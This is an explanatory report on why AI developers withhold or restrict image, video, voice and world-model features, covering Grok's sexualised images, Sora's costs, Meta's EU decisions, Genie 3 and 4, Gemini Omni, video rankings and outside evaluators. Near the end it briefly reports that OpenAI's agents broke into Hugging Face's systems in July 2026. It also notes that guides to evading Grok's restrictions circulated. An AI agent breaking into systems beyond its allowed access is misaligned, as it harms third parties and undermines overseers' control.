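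On 8 January X let only paying users create images with Grok, which greatly reduced the number of images. The following week it announced that nobody could ask Grok's account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The restrictions did not cover Grok's app or website. X was also slow to remove images Grok had already posted. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on 15 January.

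Governments responded unevenly. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* records that Indonesia blocked access to Grok, India ordered X to review Grok's technology, and France widened an existing investigation. In the United States, the tool kept running with little government intervention, according to Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026). Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June Wired still found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, and that guides to getting round the restrictions were circulating publicly.

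Grok's case supports the fear of misuse, but it is weaker evidence that a developer must withhold image editing altogether, because xAI may have made little effort to make it safe. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. She also found that none of the three annual risk reports X had filed under EU law assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Her article is an opinion piece arguing for tougher enforcement, but anyone can check the published risk reports. A developer with a larger safety team might have been able to offer most kinds of editing and block the few that caused the harm.

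ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, released its video model Seedance 2.0 in February 2026 and reportedly soon suspended one function, which produced a person's voice from a photograph. A face doesn't determine a voice, so if the voice matched, the model had probably learned the connection from videos of that person. The function would then work best on people who often appear online. It would also bypass the kind of consent check that OpenAI uses for custom voices, which compares two recordings of a speaker, because the user wouldn't need to upload a recording.

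Seedance's best-known clip, which showed Brad Pitt fighting Tom Cruise, alarmed Hollywood, but the software developer Aron Peterson questioned whether the model had generated the fight from scratch. Seedance accepts reference videos, and ByteDance's own website included an example that started from footage of stuntmen in front of a green screen. The distinction hardly matters to a studio worried about its actors' likenesses, but someone assessing whether the model can choreograph a fight needs to know whether it worked from a reference video, and can't tell from the clip alone.

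### Law

In July 2024 Meta said it would release a multimodal version of its Llama model in the coming months, but not in the European Union, "due to the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that Meta's problem was the EU's older privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), rather than the new AI Act. Meta had announced in May that it would train models on public Facebook and Instagram posts, and had sent EU users more than two billion notifications explaining how to opt out. In June it was told to pause training on EU data, and privacy regulators then sent it dozens of questions.

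Outsiders can check parts of this explanation. The limit applied to a territory, which is consistent with a legal reason. It also did little to prevent misuse, since a malicious user could use the model from another country or ignore the licence. But Meta planned to launch in the United Kingdom, which has a nearly identical privacy law. Meta said it did not see the same uncertainty there and that EU regulators took much longer to interpret existing law. The obstacle was therefore how Meta expected regulators to apply the law, which is harder for outsiders to verify than the law's text.

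Meta also planned to offer EU customers a larger, text-only Llama. Facebook posts contain text as well as pictures, so a general objection to training on them would seem to affect both models. Meta may have trained the two on different data, or it may have considered photographs of people legally riskier, but it did not explain the difference in its short statement.

Withholding a model can also put pressure on regulators. In an open letter focused on open-source and multimodal models, Meta, Ericsson and Spotify urged EU leaders to fix "inconsistent regulatory decision making", according to GZERO Media's *Meta and Co. ask EU to sync on AI laws*. A company would sign such a letter whether it faced real uncertainty or wanted looser rules, so the letter doesn't show that Meta's legal worry was insincere.

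Laws on faces and voices give developers another reason to hold features back. In Illinois, for example, a company must get consent before it collects a scan of someone's face or a voiceprint, and people can sue if it doesn't. A developer could switch a feature off in Illinois alone, but may find it simpler to apply the strictest rule everywhere. If it does, outsiders who compare the feature's availability in different places will see no difference, even though the law caused the limit.

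Copyright claims have mostly come after release. Disney sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter on 13 February 2026, alleging that the company had trained Seedance on Disney's works without paying. Paramount Skydance made similar complaints. ByteDance promised stronger safeguards on 16 February, and a month later two US senators asked it to shut the model down. It released a new version, Seedance 2.5, that July. Another company might delay its own video model for fear of similar letters, but it would have little reason to say so, because the admission could help a studio argue that the company knew of the problem.

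The clearest legal reason to withhold a modality is the EU's ban on AI-made intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, which has applied since 2 December 2026. The wording, quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), prohibits anyone from selling or using an AI system that generates or manipulates realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

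The ban covers apps built to digitally undress people and, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), also systems where such output is "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" and the provider lacks reasonable, proportionate and effective safeguards. A company with a general image editor therefore has a legal reason to keep it out of the EU until its safeguards work. How well they must work is unclear. If a filter had stopped 99 per cent of the 1.8 million images in the Times' estimate, about 18,000 would still have reached the public.

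Much of what Grok produced in January may also fall outside the ban. CCDH counted swimwear as sexual, but a picture of a woman in a bikini might not show her "intimate parts" in the legal sense. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the European Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

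Enforcement started slowly. Nine of the ten most popular undressing websites were still accessible in the EU on the ban's first day, and Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed a regulator, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. The missing regulators matter less for Grok on X, because the EU's AI Office supervises AI systems built into the largest platforms. Even when enforcement is weak, a large developer with assets in Europe has a strong reason to comply, while an anonymous website has little to lose.

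### Cost and quality

Sora is the best-documented case of a company withdrawing a multimodal product because of its cost. OpenAI's shutdown notice gave no specific reason, but the company's chief financial officer blamed a lack of computing power. Press estimates put Sora's running cost at $1 million a day. At its peak of around a million users worldwide, that would be about a dollar per user per day, or $30 a month. Users later fell below 500,000, which would have raised the daily cost to over two dollars per user if the total had stayed the same. The total probably fell too, because each video takes computing power to generate.

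OpenAI closed the app five months before the API. That order fits the cost explanation, since API customers pay for what they generate and app users could make many videos without covering their cost. But OpenAI may simply have given business customers longer notice because they had built products on Sora. Someone with access to OpenAI's financial records could tell which explanation is right. Outsiders can only infer that misuse was probably not the main reason, because OpenAI left the API open for five more months.

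"Lack of computing power" can also mean either that a company has too few machines to run a product at all, or that it has enough but earns more by using them for something else. Reports on Sora's closure mentioned a shift towards products for businesses, which suggests the second. New data centres would solve the first problem, but a company that finds video unprofitable might use any new machines for something else.

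Developers seldom announce that a feature isn't good enough to sell, so poor quality may explain more delays than they admit. In June 2024, however, OpenAI cited quality among its reasons for postponing the first trial of GPT-4o's voice mode by a month. It said it was improving the model's ability to refuse certain content and the user experience, and preparing its infrastructure for millions of people. OpenAI did not say which of these concerns about misuse, quality and capacity would have delayed the trial on its own.

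Later use can provide indirect evidence about quality. The makers of *Air Head* discarded most of their Sora footage, and paying customers might not have accepted so much waste in April 2024, regardless of OpenAI's views on deepfakes. Customers who pay for each attempt may give up after a few failures, but a feature that unreliable can still be dangerous because a malicious user needs only one success. Poor quality and a high risk of misuse can therefore both be good reasons to withhold the same model.

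### Publicity, and the case for early notice

Sceptics argue that announcing a capability without releasing it brings attention, and perhaps investment, at little risk. Outsiders can't run the model to check whether its usual output is worse than the published samples. Citing danger as the reason for withholding it makes the model seem more powerful. If the product disappoints when it comes out months later, the developer can say that the announcement only showed early research.

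The timing of some announcements supports this view. In February 2024, OpenAI showed the first Sora clips on the same day that Google announced Gemini 1.5. That May, it demonstrated GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference. Both dates make sense if OpenAI wanted to compete for attention, but they don't explain why it delayed a release. A company that times its announcements for publicity may still have good reasons to wait.

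The developer also risks more than some sceptics suggest. Google's *Hands-on with Gemini* video drew criticism within days. But the critics relied largely on what Google itself had disclosed about how it made the video, so a developer that cares only about its image has a reason to disclose as little as possible.

Developers reply that early notice gives society time to prepare. OpenAI made this argument for Voice Engine, and urged banks to stop using voices to verify their customers. The argument has some force, because a bank needs months to replace a security check and it is better to start before criminals can buy the tool. Publishing nothing until launch would protect a developer from the charge of seeking publicity, but it would leave everyone else less prepared.

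How much an announcement helps others prepare depends on its contents. A few clips are enough to show a bank that voice copying exists. To decide how urgently to act, the bank needs to know how often a copied voice passes a check like its own over an ordinary phone line, and how long a voice sample the copying requires. A polished video with no failure rates helps the developer's reputation more than the bank's security. A company that builds deepfake detectors needs hundreds of outputs, including bad ones. If a developer's main aim is to help others prepare, it should be willing to share such material, since doing so takes little effort and doesn't require releasing the model.

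A company can want attention and also believe that its warning is useful, and people within it may have different motives. Outsiders don't need to know why the company made an announcement to judge whether it helped people prepare.

### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts something about who gets access, when release comes, and whether limits differ between countries.

| Reason for holding back | Who gets access first | What release follows | Differences between countries |
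|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | People the developer has vetted | A new safeguard | Small, since misuse crosses borders |
| Law | Anyone in a country that permits it | A ruling, a licence or a change in the law | Large, unless the developer applies the strictest rule everywhere |
| Cost | People who pay the most | New computing capacity or a cheaper model | Small |
| Quality | People who will report faults | A visible improvement | Small, except between languages |
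| Publicity | People who will show off good results | A rival's launch | Depends on where the developer wants attention |

Grok's restrictions match several rows. Limiting images to paying users fits the cost explanation, but it also reduces misuse, because payment makes users easier to identify and deters some of them. The ban on sexually revealing pictures of real people was a safeguard against misuse. Particle.news reports that X and xAI also blocked the feature where it was illegal, which suggests a legal reason. But a company concerned only with misuse would also have restricted the app and website. Leaving them open makes more sense if the company mainly wanted to stop publicly visible abuse.

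GPT-4o's image output fits the misuse explanation poorly, because OpenAI released it with looser content policies than before. If OpenAI had delayed it mainly to prevent misuse, one would expect stricter policies at launch, or evidence of a new safeguard that made the looser ones safe. OpenAI may have had such evidence, or it may have changed its mind about how much risk was acceptable. Custom Voices fits better, because customers must now provide recorded consent, a condition OpenAI had proposed two years earlier. But customers must also go through the sales team, which is how a company would find its most profitable customers.

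A single release soon after a rival's launch is very weak evidence that competition caused the release. If rivals' important launches came at random, once every three weeks on average, about 28 per cent of all release dates would fall within a week after one by chance alone. Even several such coincidences need to be compared with how often rivals launch something.

Safeguards, extra capacity and better quality often arrive in the same launch, so even a full record of dates may not show which one the developer was waiting for. A developer could make its reason much easier to check by naming the condition for release in advance. For example, it could publish a test and say it will release image editing when its filter misses fewer than one in a thousand attempts to undress a real person. Outsiders could then see whether it released the feature without meeting the condition, or met the condition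 and still withheld it. They couldn't check a promise to release it "when we are confident it is safe", because any release date would be consistent with that.

### Delay when rivals sell a similar tool

Other companies already sold voice-cloning products when OpenAI announced Voice Engine. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* (March 2025) examines how easily someone could use such products without the speaker's permission. The American consumer organisation tested products from six companies, using existing audio of an employee. IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) reports that ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only required users to confirm that they had a legal right to the voice, by ticking a box or making a similar statement. Descript asked for a recording of a consent statement,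 but Consumer Reports noted that users could easily get round this. Resemble AI also made misuse somewhat harder.

Four of the six companies asked for only a name or an email address to open an account, so they would struggle to identify a fraudster afterwards. One company in the test said it already screens customers and blocks the voices of hundreds of public figures, according to Biometric Update's *Hi mom, it's me*. Such a list might protect public figures, but it would not stop a criminal from cloning the voice of a pensioner's grandson, which is more useful for stealing the pensioner's savings.

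The test shows that criminals had alternatives to Voice Engine. It does not show how many of them used those alternatives, or whether OpenAI's model would have fooled more people. Both matter for the value of delay. Suppose that a share *s* of the people who would have misused a withheld tool switch to a rival's, and that the rival's tool causes *r* times as much harm in their hands. The delay then prevents this share of the harm:

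1 − *s* × *r*

Suppose a developer delays releasing a tool, and a rival offers a similar one. If 90 per cent of would-be abusers switch to the rival's tool and it works 80 per cent as well, the delay prevents 28 per cent of the harm. If only 10 per cent switch, the delay prevents 92 per cent. If everyone switches and the tools are equally good, the delay prevents none of the harm.

Nobody has measured *s* for voice copying, but it probably differs greatly between kinds of abuse. An organised fraudster will look for the product with the weakest checks, so one careful company can do little to stop them. Casual abusers may not bother to look. Tools for undressing people in images existed long before January 2026, yet Grok produced millions of sexualised images, a scale that surprised experts on harassment. One of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.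 Videos take more work than pictures, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many Grok users would never have gone to a specialist site. Keeping a tool out of a popular app can therefore prevent a lot of casual abuse even when similar tools are for sale elsewhere.

Restricting Grok would do little to protect the people pictured if X kept advertising other undressing tools to its users. AlgorithmWatch, a German research and advocacy group, found a post on X that asked readers whether they had ever wanted to see a neighbour without clothes. Marsh argues in *Sexualized images on X* that the problem there goes much further than Grok, and says that X blocked AlgorithmWatch's research into it.

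Delaying a release also harms people who would benefit from the tool, such as patients who have lost their speech. Rivals' products reduce this harm too, because patients can turn to them just as fraudsters can. But a hospital that insists on proper consent and privacy protections may have fewer products to choose from than a fraudster who will use anything.

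## 2025 and 2026: world models for chosen testers, and speech editing held back

Sora produces a fixed video, while a world model generates an environment as the user moves through it, so a recording shows only one user's visit and other visits will differ. Google DeepMind announced Genie 3 with such recordings in August 2025 and Genie 4 in October 2026, and at first gave each model only to chosen testers. In May 2026, Google released a video generator called Gemini Omni but withheld speech and audio editing for further testing.

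### How Genie 3 generates a world

A Genie 3 user describes a place in text and then moves through it. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) reports that the model generates 24 frames a second at 720p. It bases every frame on the description, the user's moves and the earlier frames.

An ordinary video game stores its world as data, so it keeps a statue's shape and position after the player walks away. Some AI methods also build an explicit three-dimensional scene, but Genie 3 does not. When the user turns back to the statue, the model has to redraw it from the earlier frames in which it appeared. This lets the world change freely, but later frames build on any mistake in an earlier one. Parker-Holder and Fruchter write that inaccuracies tend to accumulate, and that generating a world this way is generally harder than generating an entire video.

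They claimed that worlds stayed largely consistent for several minutes, and that the model's visual memory extended back up to one minute. These are different properties. A street can keep the same style, weather and light for three minutes even though a bakery the user passed two minutes ago has become a bank. With a one-minute memory, the model would no longer have a view of the bakery to copy.

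As evidence, the announcement showed frames from a Greek temple at 0, 20 and 40 seconds, with trees that stayed the same as they went in and out of view. In another clip, someone rolled blue paint onto a wall, turned away and looked back, and TechRadar's *Google Genie 3 lets you create 3D worlds* noted that the stripes were still in the right places. The page also had menus from which readers could pick a setting and an event, or a goal for an AI agent called SIMA, and watch the result. TechRadar described some of these as demos that readers could try. But a developer can record every combination in a short menu in advance, so readers who pick from one may only be choosing among recorded clips.

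Google gave "a small cohort of academics and creators" early access to Genie 3, partly to learn about risks. Parker-Holder and Fruchter wrote that the model's open-ended, real-time abilities created new safety challenges, but did not specify them. One likely challenge is that a service can check a finished video before anyone sees it, but must check a live world while someone is using it. Jackson (2025), in *Google's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training*, wrote instead that access was limited because sessions of a few minutes were too short to be useful. Google's announcement lists the short sessions as a limitation, but not as the reason for withholding the model.

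### Sixty seconds in public

American subscribers to Google's most expensive AI plan could use Genie 3 from 29 January 2026 through a web app called Project Genie. The plan cost $250 a month, according to PC Gamer's *Google's new AI 'world model' has seemingly spooked videogame investors*. Rivas and colleagues warned that characters could be slow to respond and that worlds might not follow the prompt or real physics. Sessions ended after 60 seconds. The app also lacked promptable events, which let a user type "make it rain" while exploring.

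That time limit kept anyone from testing the claim of consistency over several minutes. The memory claim was nearly as hard to test, because checking whether a model retains something from a minute earlier requires a session longer than a minute.

Users could test Genie's memory over shorter periods in a world Google supplied, where they steer an orb that leaves a trail of paint. Google Labs describes this as "testing Genie's memory of your actions". A reviewer for The Verge, whose account Digitpatrox reposted, found that Genie sometimes failed to preserve streaks the orb had left earlier in the minute. Occasionally the orb stopped laying paint. In Google's racetrack world, part of the track turned into grass near the end of the session. The reviewer said poor office Wi-Fi may have caused some of the trouble, but a bad connection is more likely to delay a turn than to erase paint.

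The August clip and the January review can both be accurate. Genie 3 could preserve paint, as Google had shown, but not reliably. A gap in the trail could mean that the model had lost the paint or that the ball had never laid any. The reviewer knew which because they were steering and had watched the ball go past, but someone viewing the same session might not.

Another reviewer got better results. In *I built marshmallow castles in Google’s new AI world generator*, the model mostly kept objects in place when the user looked away and back, though a second mug appeared on one desk. Perhaps a mug on a desk is easy to redraw because desks in the training data often had mugs on them, while a trail of paint follows whatever route the user took. Two people trying different worlds for a minute at a time can't establish whether that explanation is right. Both reviewers had trouble with the controls.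 The Verge's reviewer complained of lag, and the other found that keys often did nothing or sent the character the wrong way.

Some faults may have come from Google's image generator, Nano Banana Pro, rather than from Genie 3. Project Genie uses the image generator to let users preview and adjust a picture of their world before entering it. If the preview shows a bicycle with three wheels, the image generator made the error, and a world model that preserves the third wheel is working correctly.

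The app's safeguards changed within days. According to PC Gamer, The Verge had made imitations of Nintendo games, but reported that the app stopped accepting prompts to recreate *Super Mario 64* before its article came out. A reader who tried the same prompt afterwards would have been refused, and could have wrongly concluded that the reviewer had exaggerated.

Outsiders also tried inputs that had little to do with games. For Starling Lab's *World Model News* (2026), a member of the Stanford laboratory uploaded Dorothea Lange's 1930s photograph of migrant workers and within seconds was walking around inside it. When the user turned around, the model showed a dusty, period-accurate scene behind the camera, none of which Lange had photographed. The trial reveals a way to mislead people that viewers would not have thought of from Google's clips of imaginary places, because the user starts with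 a genuine historical document and the model adds false evidence of what lay around it. A single trial can't show how often the model invents surroundings this convincing.

Investors reacted before anyone had systematically tested Project Genie. The day after the launch, shares in Take-Two, the publisher of *Grand Theft Auto*, closed 7.9 per cent lower, Roblox fell about 13 per cent and Unity, which makes software for building games, fell about 24 per cent, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Google's Project Genie sparks fall in gaming shares*. Andrew Green, who runs Storygrounds, called the product a "laggy, inconsistent tech demo that forgets its own paint trails". PC Gamer cautioned that Project Genie might not have caused the falls. If it did, investors thought a product offering a minute of unreliable exploration threatened companies whose games people play for hundreds of hours.

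In May 2026, Google opened Project Genie to eligible subscribers worldwide on a plan that then cost $200 a month, according to Google's *Simulate real-world places with Project Genie and Street View*. A researcher in Berlin could now pay to test it, almost ten months after the first clips. Sessions still lasted 60 seconds, according to Engadget's *Project Genie adds Google Street View integration*. The update also let users start from Street View pictures of places in the United States, so testers could compare the model's output with the real places. Google admits that Genie 3 can't reproduce real places with perfect accuracy, and anyone who knows a street can move through the simulation past the edge of the starting picture and note what the model gets wrong.

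### What a recording leaves out

A clip doesn't show when the user pressed a key, so if the picture turns half a second late, the user just seems to have decided to turn half a second later. The lag that bothered both reviewers in January would therefore be invisible in a recording of the same session. Viewers also have to trust the developer's description to know that someone was steering, because an ordinary video generator could make a clip of a camera gliding through a canyon.

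The recording also follows a single route. If the user can go forward, turn left, turn right or stop in each second, there are over a million possible routes through the first ten seconds (4¹⁰). Most would reveal nothing new, but a few would show whether the model draws a place the same way when the user sees it again. A camera that moves steadily forward never tests this, while a user who turns round every ten seconds tests it six times a minute. A claim that a world is "consistent for one minute" can therefore be true on the first route and false on the second.

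Longer sessions give faults more time to appear. Assume that a world has a 99 per cent chance of staying consistent in each second, whatever happened before. The chance that it stays consistent for *t* seconds is

0.99ᵗ

which is about 90 per cent after 10 seconds, 55 per cent after 60 and 30 per cent after 120. Half of all sessions would have gone wrong by the 69th second. A developer could still get an unbroken two-minute recording in three or four attempts on average, and the selection effect, familiar from Sora's clips, would hide the others. To make two-minute sessions as reliable as one-minute sessions had been, the developer would have to halve the failure rate per second.

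The constant 99 per cent is a simplification, and probably generous for a model that builds each frame on earlier ones. If the chance fell to 98 per cent per second after the first minute, only 16 per cent of two-minute sessions would stay consistent throughout. Viewers could not tell which assumption was closer from the first ten seconds of a developer's footage.

Someone with access could measure the decline by repeating a fixed sequence of moves, such as looking at a red door, turning away for 20 seconds and turning back. Running the sequence a hundred times and counting how often the door was still there and still red would give the success rate to within about ten percentage points. Repeating the test while turning away for 5, 10 and 40 seconds would show how quickly the memory fades. A tester using the 60-second prototype could have done this only for periods of less than a minute,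 and would have had to press the keys by hand or automate the web page.

### Genie 4's time limit

Google DeepMind announced Genie 4 in October 2026. The model produces more realistic visuals than Genie 3 and adds sound and characters that can talk to the user. The company said it was "coming soon" to subscribers and some developers, but gave no date.

Sources gave different figures for how long a Genie 4 session could last. The Indian Express reported in October that the model could keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, double its predecessor's limit. Google had claimed several minutes for Genie 3, so "double" makes sense only as a comparison with the 60-second public version or with the one-minute memory. Google listed "a few minutes of continuous interaction" among Genie 4's limitations. When subscribers got the model on 18 November, the official page gave a session length of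 about one minute, according to Mynavi News. On the same day, Google extended Genie 3's sessions to as much as three minutes, longer than the newer model's.

| Date | Model and users | Stated length | Text changes during a session |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Genie 3, chosen academics and creators | A few minutes | Yes |
| January 2026 | Genie 3, American subscribers | 60 seconds | No |
| October 2026 | Genie 4, trusted testers | Two minutes or "a few minutes" | Yes |
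| November 2026 | Genie 4, subscribers | About one minute | Yes |
| November 2026 | Genie 3, subscribers | Up to three minutes | Yes |

Google may have shortened Genie 4's public sessions to save computing power or because worlds became incoherent in the second minute. Subscribers can't tell which, because sessions end before any incoherence would appear. Genie 3 subscribers got longer sessions and text-driven events 15 months after Google had announced them. Testers could then check the claims of August 2025, but only on an updated service, so a good result would not prove that the original model had been as good.

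Google's list of Genie 4's faults is frank but includes no failure rates. Objects and details drift, especially in long sessions, after several complicated edits, or as the user moves around. The list also covers interactions between characters, real places, legible text, session length and the accuracy of sound. Four of the six limitations also appeared in the Genie 3 announcement, in similar words. Without failure rates for both models, readers can't tell whether Genie 4 is ten times better at drawing text or hardly better at all. At the November launch, Google added slow camera response to the problems it was still working on, according to IT Home's *史诗级进化！谷歌 Genie 4 世界模型开放体验* (2026). That problem would have been hard to spot in the October clips.

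The prompts printed beside those clips reveal more about the model's faults than the clips do. One includes the words "exactly two axolotls, no more" and ends with an instruction not to mix animal species or add legs. Another, for a city street, specifies that not all the cars should be taxis and that people must not all look identical. The writer probably added these instructions after seeing such errors, though they could have been precautions. If Google did revise its prompts after failures to get the published clips, it did what the Parti researchers had done in 2022. The printed prompts also describe only the scene, so a reader who copies one still doesn't know which way the original user turned.

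*Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) asks whether the system maintains a reliable world or mainly predicts what the world should look like next. In the newsletter's example, a user goes round a corner and comes back to find that a castle has gained a tower. Either version would look fine in a clip. The change matters little to a film-maker trying out a shot, but game designers and people training robots to navigate need the castle to stay the same.

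Google is experimenting with Genie 4 for robotics. In one demonstration, a simulated humanoid robot called Apollo plays draughts. A separate model, Gemini 4 Argon, divides the task into steps and passes them to Genie 4 as text while the scene is being generated. The video is good evidence that Genie 4 can illustrate written steps, but much weaker evidence that it can predict what a real robot would do, because a written step such as "the robot picks up a piece" may lead it to draw a successful grip. A more informative test would give Genie 4 the robot's joint movements, including some from real attempts in which the piece slipped, and check whether the simulated piece slipped too.

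Even when no robot is involved, other Gemini models interpret the user's typed instructions and help keep the world coherent. According to Mynavi News, in Google's demonstrations with AI agents, Gemini 3.8 Flash also monitors the scene, checks whether each step has succeeded and revises the plan. Testers therefore measure the combined system, and their results could change if Google replaced the Gemini model, even if Genie 4 stayed the same.

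Google tested Genie 4's safety internally before the October preview, but its page gives no results. Google adds an invisible SynthID watermark to the model's video and audio, and since November it has said that it screens all user inputs to Project Genie and all its outputs. Outsiders could begin to check those safeguards in November, when Rivas and Kumar announced access for eligible subscribers. This came 22 days after the first clips, compared with almost six months for Genie 3. A day later, Google's *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API* announced access for developers, with keyboard controls and live text prompts. Researchers can now try to script the red-door test and run it overnight, for absences that fit within the session limit.

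### Gemini Omni without speech editing

World models went to chosen testers as whole systems. With Gemini Omni, Google released the video generator but held back the speech-editing functions, much as OpenAI had done with voice copying. According to GMI Cloud's *Gemini Omni Flash API Usage Guide*, developers using the preview could generate clips of 3 to 10 seconds from a text prompt and guide the result with pictures or an existing video. GMI Cloud, which sells access to AI models, charged $0.10 per second of video. An outsider could therefore generate 300 ten-second clips for $300, enough to catch almost any fault that affects at least one clip in a hundred, but could not run the same test on speech editing because Google had not released it.

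Editing speech in a video changes what a person appears to say in otherwise real footage. The face, room and clothes are genuine, so a viewer who compares them with other recordings of the event will find nothing wrong. For the edit to be convincing, the model has to produce the new words in the same voice and match them to the mouth movements. A tester who sees the model change the colour of a jacket can't infer that it can do either.

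Tests of the picture filters don't apply to speech editing either. If someone alters one sentence of an interview to announce that polling stations are closed, the filters have nothing to catch, as with a false news video made with Sora 2. GMI Cloud notes that Omni's videos carry a SynthID watermark and content credentials, which record a file's origin. These could warn viewers that someone had used an AI tool on the interview, but viewers would also need to know which sentence was altered.

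Genie 4's characters have talked to subscribers since November, but Google has held back speech editing. Editing speech poses a greater risk to people's reputations than voicing an invented character, because the footage people want to edit usually shows someone real.

Google requires an identity check for personal avatars, which put the user's own likeness into a video. Outsiders can test such a check without access to speech editing by having one volunteer try to create an avatar of another, with that person's consent. Even a perfect check would only stop users from making avatars of other people. People who appear in footage that a user uploads for editing would need a separate safeguard.

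Google updated Omni in August and again in November. Its developer documentation for version 1.1, *使用 Gemini Omni Flash 生成和编辑视频*, lists output resolutions from 360p to 4K. Version 1.2 can make and edit clips of up to 15 seconds, according to *Gemini Omni Flash*, a guide from Pletor, another company that offers the model. The guide lists four modes: starting from a first frame, using reference material, editing, and extending a clip. None is called speech editing, which suggests that Google had not promoted it as a main feature of the new version. But "editing" could include sound, and a reseller may not offer everything that Google does. A user could test this directly by uploading a volunteer's recorded sentence and asking the model to replace one word. If the word changed, the function would be available to that user, but if it didn't, a filter could have blocked the request.

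### What video rankings measure

Independent rankings remove some of the developer's control over the evidence. In the usual design, the organiser gives two models the same prompt and shows visitors both videos without naming the models. Visitors vote for the one they prefer, and a formula turns many such votes into ratings. On the Elo scale, which comes from chess, the expected chance that model A beats model B is

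P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. A lead of 50 points means that A should win about 57 per cent of the time, and a lead of 100 points about 64 per cent. Two models can therefore be several places apart in a ranking although viewers prefer the lower one in more than four comparisons out of ten. With 200 direct votes, the margin of error on a winning percentage is about seven points either way, so a 50-point lead is barely distinguishable from a tie unless the models have faced each other more often or votes against other models help to separate them.

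A ranking based on votes is much better evidence of ordinary quality than a developer's gallery if the organiser writes the prompts and publishes the first result each time. A high place for Omni would show that people like the videos it makes from that kind of prompt. The ranking would not reflect Omni's speech editing, however good, because voters can't compare outputs that nobody outside the company can generate.

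Rankings are also insensitive to rare faults. If a model wins 60 per cent of its comparisons, and one in a hundred of its clips then develops a fault so bad that it always loses, the model's winning share falls to 59.4 per cent and its rating drops by about four points. A fault that voters don't notice, such as a close resemblance to a private person, doesn't lower the rating at all, and a convincing likeness of a film star might even win votes.

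A rating also depends on the version and settings tested. Pletor advises users to draft at 360p or 720p and then enlarge the clips worth keeping with a separate tool. If a ranking used enlarged clips, the rating would partly reflect that tool. If it used drafts, users who pay for 4K would see sharper video than the voters did. A rating that the ten-second preview earned in May also can't be assumed to apply to the 15-second version released in November.

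Voting on clips works even less well for world models. Viewers can judge which recording looks better, but they can't test whether a world stays consistent, such as whether a castle gains a tower when someone walks around it. A fair comparison would have to let each voter steer both worlds, preferably with an instruction to return to something they had already seen.

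## What outside testers are given, and what the law requires

Public rankings can cover only capabilities the public can use, so until a developer releases a modality, independent evidence about it has to come from outside testers the developer has given access. These testers have usually had a few days or weeks with a model and limited freedom to report what they found. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting a few testers work inside the companies for longer, but mainly to study weapons risks and whether models obey their developers.

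### Who gets in

OpenAI named five outside testers in a survey response printed in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025): the American and British governments' AI safety institutes, and the private organisations METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. Its agreements with the two government institutes are voluntary, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

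*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed outside assessment as it stood in December 2025. Most evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user. Those given access before launch rarely got it more than a few weeks ahead. Google DeepMind often mentioned outside assessors without naming them, so readers could not ask them what they had tried. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, so they know these problems at first hand but would also benefit if companies commissioned more audits.

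Outside evaluators can be given very little time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that they had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit had six days in total on site at OpenAI to find out why, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below a human researcher's.

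### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies and publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said that on 5 October both companies were still negotiating for strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. Reuters had also seen an existing contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

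On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR "employee-like access". Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can dispute a redaction publicly without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic gives newer partners less access. At the lowest of its three levels, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish.

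OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with four evaluators. The table sets out the main arrangements at both companies. It draws on Reuters' reporting and thezvi's commentary *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes the terms at length. "Alignment" means how well a model's behaviour matches its developers' intentions.

| Evaluator | Subject | Terms |
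|---|---|---|
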